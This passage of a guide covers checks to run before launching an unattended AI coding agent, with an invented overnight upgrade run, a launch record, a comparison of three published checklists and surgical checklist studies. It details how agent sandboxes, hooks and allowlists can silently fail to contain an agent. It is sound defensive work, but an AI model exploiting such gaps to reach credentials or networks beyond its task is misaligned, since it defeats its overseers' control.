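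The agent should then start in the environment that passed, since a rebuilt one may differ. The rehearsal has installed packages and written files there, so the launcher repeats the short probes just before it starts the agent. It also returns the repository to its starting commit but keeps the installed packages.

When a probe fails, the owner fixes the setup script, not the running environment, and goes back to the build step. The owner needs to make new copies only if somebody has changed the files since the last ones were made.

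### An invented overnight run

The people, company and figures in this example are invented. Ilse is a developer at a company that processes card payments for small shops. She wants an agent to upgrade the web framework in the `payments-api` repository to a new major version, along with about 30 packages that depend on the framework. The agent will work from 22:00 to 06:00 and leave its commits on a branch for her to read. It will run in a virtual machine on a shared server that Marek, the platform engineer, looks after.

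The first pass started at 15:30, and the copying step revealed two problems before anyone had built anything. Git listed 11 commits on two local branches that Ilse had never pushed, including a half-finished fix for a rounding error. The list of ignored files included the folder `data/labelled`, which held 1,912 made-up transactions that her colleague Ruben had sorted by hand into fraudulent and honest ones over several weeks. Ruben had assumed that Git was tracking them.

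With copies of both in place, Marek built the environment and ran the probes. Three failed:

- The mount list showed Ilse's `~/.config` folder inside the virtual machine, under the name `/setup`, and a probe changed a marker file there. Ilse had added the mount months earlier so that an agent's commits would carry her name.
- The secret scan found a GitHub token in an environment variable. GitHub reported that the token had the `repo` scope, which covers every repository its owner can change. For Ilse, that meant all 46 of the company's repositories. She had created the token to download one private package.
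- A connection opened to `refunds.corp.example`, the internal service where staff issue refunds. The allowlist contained `*.corp.example`, which somebody had added so that agents could reach the company's package mirror.

Marek also probed the production database, and that check passed because the proxy forwards only web traffic and couldn't connect to it. If he had tested only the database, he would have concluded that the internal network was closed.

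Any one of the three failures would have stopped the launch. The launcher deleted the environment, and the two of them repaired the setup.

| First pass | Repair | Second pass |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Two unpushed branches | Ilse pushed both | The server's branch IDs match hers |
| Ignored data folder | Ruben copied it to storage that the run cannot log in to, and Marek made the agent's mount of it read-only | A restored copy matches the checksums, and a write to the mounted folder fails |
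| Mounted configuration folder | Marek removed the mount and set a separate Git name for the agent | A search for the marker finds nothing |
| Token with organisation-wide write access | Ilse put the private package on the mirror and revoked the token | The scan finds no token, and GitHub's command-line tool reports no login |
| Reachable refunds service | Marek replaced the wildcard with the mirror's full name | The refunds service records no connection, and the mirror still delivers a package |

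Ilse could have replaced the token with a narrower one, but the agent doesn't need to push. In the morning she can fetch its commits into a clean clone. If the server's disk fails overnight, she loses the agent's work but can run the job again.

The second pass began at 20:10 with a fresh copy, because two colleagues had committed work since the afternoon. All the probes passed. In the rehearsal, all 412 of the project's tests passed without the limits, but 3 failed with them because they wrote receipts to a protected system folder. Marek could have fixed this in seconds in the running environment, but he changed the image instead, so the launcher had to rebuild it and repeat the probes before the tests could pass.

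One other item was still open. Marek runs a full test restore of the company's shared backup every week, and the test was two days late. He waived it for this run because the team had tested other copies of the work at risk that day.

At 21:55 Ilse went through what the run could still destroy: the fresh clone, a disposable test database and its own work from that night. She could recreate all three. The agent could contact only the mirror, which accepts no uploads, and the model's service, to which the company already sends its code. It might also write bad code, so she planned to read the changes before building them. She set limits of eight hours and $60 and started the run at 22:00.

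The afternoon's repairs took far longer than the checks, but most of them will last. Marek's setup script no longer contains the mount or the wildcard, so the next job on that server starts with fewer faults.

### How long a result stays valid

A probe result describes one environment at one moment. It lasts until something that could alter the result changes.

| Change | Why the old result no longer applies | What to repeat |
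| :- | :- | :- |
| Somebody resumes a stopped session | The harness may load other settings and inherit credentials from a new shell | All probes |
| New mount | More files are within reach | File probes and the secret scan, plus copies of anything newly writable |
| Renewed token | It may belong to another account or carry other permissions | Account, permission and expiry queries |
| Added tool | It brings its own login, file access and network connection | Every probe, through that tool |
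| Subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) on another machine | That machine has its own mounts, logins and network | Everything except copies that machine cannot touch |
| Changed image or harness version | The limits may work differently | Build, probes and rehearsal |
| Somebody edits files after the copy | The recovery point is older than the work | The copy |

Apache Magpie tells users to repeat its verification after every Claude Code upgrade, in case "a denial silently turns into an allow". It also fingerprints the files that make up the secure setup. If an upgrade changes the fingerprint, the user gets a reminder to update the setup. Otherwise the reminder comes weekly. These reminders never block work, which is reasonable when somebody is there to read them, but an unattended launcher should refuse to start instead.

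A fingerprint can miss changes made elsewhere. If an administrator gives the agent's role more permissions or opens a route to another network, the files on the agent's machine stay the same. The launcher therefore has to repeat the permission queries and network probes each time, even when the fingerprint matches.

In May 2026, Apache Magpie pinned Claude Code to one version so that updates would not affect security without review. It now installs the latest version because each release brings new security fixes. That is sensible, but an update may now change the harness between the afternoon's probes and the evening's launch. Recording the version at both times shows whether it did.

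Time alone is a weaker reason to recheck, though people do forget what they have changed. NVIDIA gives the example of rebuilding virtual machines weekly, because old sandboxes collect credentials, code and temporary files from earlier jobs. The weekly interval looks like a rule of thumb for both organisations. Short probes take minutes, so every launch should include them.

Nobody will be there to repeat the checks if the tools or mounts change during an unattended run, or if the agent starts a subagent on another machine. The launcher should therefore lock the list of tools and mounts and refuse subagents on other machines. If the job needs those machines, each one has to pass the checklist before the run starts.

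### What to record and who may waive an item

After an accident, the owner needs to know what the agent could reach and which copy to restore. Before the next launch, the same record shows what has changed. Ilse's record could be as short as this:

```
Run:          payments-api upgrade, owner Ilse, 22:00-06:00, limit $60
Environment:  image 7c41d0, built 21:38, repository at commit 9e0f2ab
Writable:     fresh clone, temporary folder, test database
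Identities:   model service only; the proxy holds the key
Network:      package mirror, model service
Copies:       repository 20:12; labelled data 17:05, restored and compared
Probes:       31 passed, 0 failed, 0 unknown; short set repeated 21:52
Waived:       weekly backup restore, by Marek, for this run only
Decision:     start, Ilse, 21:55
```

The launcher should save the probes' raw output alongside this summary, somewhere the agent cannot write. If the record contains only ticks, nobody can later tell whether a probe tested the right thing.

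The record must not contain secrets, and a badly designed check can put them there. The May version of Apache Magpie's guide had users test file protection by asking the agent to print their Amazon credentials file. If the protection had failed, the command would have displayed the secret key in the session. The current guide tests only whether the file is readable, and it lists environment variables by name, without their values. It warns users never to print a credential file as a test.

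A waiver is a decision to start the run even though a checklist item has failed or has no answer. The person who would bear the loss or the person who is responsible for the item should make that decision. Ruben can accept a risk to his labelled data, but Ilse can't accept it for him just because she wants the upgrade by morning. The agent should never be able to grant a waiver, and its account should not be able to edit the file that lists them.

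Each waiver should name the item, the reason, the person and the run, and expire when the run ends. NVIDIA's security team argues that software should never remember approvals, because one legitimate approval can let a harmful action through later. A waiver that carries over to the next run has the same flaw, since the reason for it may no longer hold.

NVIDIA also recommends organisation-wide lists of forbidden actions that no individual can override. An organisation might use such a list to forbid launching any run that has a credential that can change live systems, or that can destroy valuable data with no backup. A developer who works alone can still set these rules before there is a job waiting to start.

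### Three published checklists compared

yurukusa's *Autonomous Pre-Flight Checklist* is a personal list of 14 checks for running Claude Code unattended. Apache Magpie's current guide ends with 18 verification checks, up from 7 in May. NVIDIA's guidance sets out three mandatory controls and several recommended ones. In the table below, "observed" means that the user tries something or inspects the actual state. "Declared" means that the user confirms a setting or follows a requirement without testing its effect.

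| Item | yurukusa | Apache Magpie | NVIDIA |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Writes outside the workspace | Absent; a simulation tests a block on certain destructive commands | Declared | Declared |
| Reading credential files | Absent; a hook blocks committing them | Observed | Declared |
| Credentials in environment variables | Absent | Observed | Declared |
| What a token permits | Absent | Absent | Declared |
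| Network destinations | Absent | Observed for one site, though a command rule may refuse the attempt first | Declared |
| Programs outside the sandbox | Absent | Declared | Declared |
| The agent's own settings files | Absent | Declared | Declared |
| Ordinary work still succeeds | Absent | Observed, with a read and a write in the project | Absent |
| Uncommitted changes | Observed | Absent | Absent |
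| Unpushed branches and ignored files | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Backups | Declared | Absent | Absent |
| Test of restoring a copy | Absent | Absent | Absent |

All three would have let Ilse's run start while the two branches were unpushed and Ruben's data was unprotected. yurukusa comes closest to preventing this, since it requires users to commit or stash their changes and work on a separate branch. But the stash and the branch stay in the local repository, so a failure that destroys the files could destroy them too.

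Most of yurukusa's items are checks that a hook is installed. According to one item, the hooks need a small program called `jq` to read their input and "silently fail" without it, so a user could install every hook and have none of them working. The list also includes a diagnostic command and a simulated test of dangerous commands, which are more useful than the other items, but the simulation tests only the hook, not a limit.

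Apache Magpie's list is the most careful about observing what the sandbox does. Its read-protection test needs a file that is known to exist on the host. Without one, the result is "inconclusive" until the user checks from outside the sandbox. But most of the other checks only read settings, and several rely on someone answering a prompt before a command makes changes outside the sandbox, which nobody can do in an unattended run.

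NVIDIA's guidance covers files, credentials and networks most thoroughly, but contains no probes. Its last paragraph advises organisations to validate their sandboxes regularly but doesn't explain how. It deals with hostile instructions hidden in what an agent reads and leaves the agent's own mistakes to the user. That explains why it doesn't mention backups, which matter just as much when the agent deletes something by accident.

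### Do checklists turn into box-ticking?

People often object that checklist users learn to tick the boxes without looking. yurukusa's page makes this easy, because a single installation command "covers checks 1-6". None of the three lists includes data on whether its users have fewer accidents. Surgeons, however, have tested a checklist on many thousands of patients, with mixed results.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) evaluates a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. The surgical team confirms the items aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Eight hospitals around the world recorded results for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, and deaths and complications both fell sharply.

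Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and all of the province's hospitals adopted one within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 hospitals and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

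Neither study had a control group, so other changes could have affected the results. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues addressed this with a randomised trial in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. In their stepped-wedge design, groups start using the list one after another in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Haugen (2018) gives the results from the two Norwegian hospitals that took part.

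| Study | Size | Deaths, without and with the list | Complications, without and with the list |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals, 7,688 patients | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, 215,711 procedures | 0.71% and 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% and 3.82%, not significant |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2 hospitals | 1.6% and 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% and 12.4% |

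The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a fall in deaths close to the halving in the first study. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is still possible. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since 61% of the procedures were outpatient, compared with about 10% in the first study. But Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths among inpatients or emergency patients either.

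The way hospitals introduced the list may explain part of the difference. In the first study, each hospital had a local leader and support from management. The researchers showed each leader where the hospital's practice was weak, and the staff adapted the list and received training. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of introduction or education programme.

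The reported figures on compliance are also hard to believe. Ontario's hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010 onwards. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* takes its title from a commentary on the study. In the first study, the share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps recorded rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so even hospitals that were trying hard missed at least one step for more than four patients in ten.

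Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among those patients, but the researchers warn that selection, rather than full completion of the checklist, probably explains much of this. For example, staff may skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die.

Results from surgical checklists show that ticked boxes are poor evidence that anyone did the checks. Saving each probe's output makes it much harder to tick a box for a check that never happened. The surgical results can't show how well a launch checklist works, because a surgical checklist depends on people talking to each other, while most launch checks can run as a script.

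A scripted check can keep passing after it has stopped testing anything. For example, a network probe that passes when it can't reach an outside server will also pass if that server has shut down. The platform engineer can catch this by occasionally planting a fault, such as a mounted folder that resembles a home directory or an extra entry in the allowlist. If the launcher still starts the run, the check for that fault is broken.

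Checks that people do by hand are more likely to become routine. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as they went through more prompts, so a launch checklist should require as few human judgements as possible. Ilse's script could list only the ignored files that have appeared since the last launch, so that Ruben would review three or four new names instead of several hundred familiar ones.
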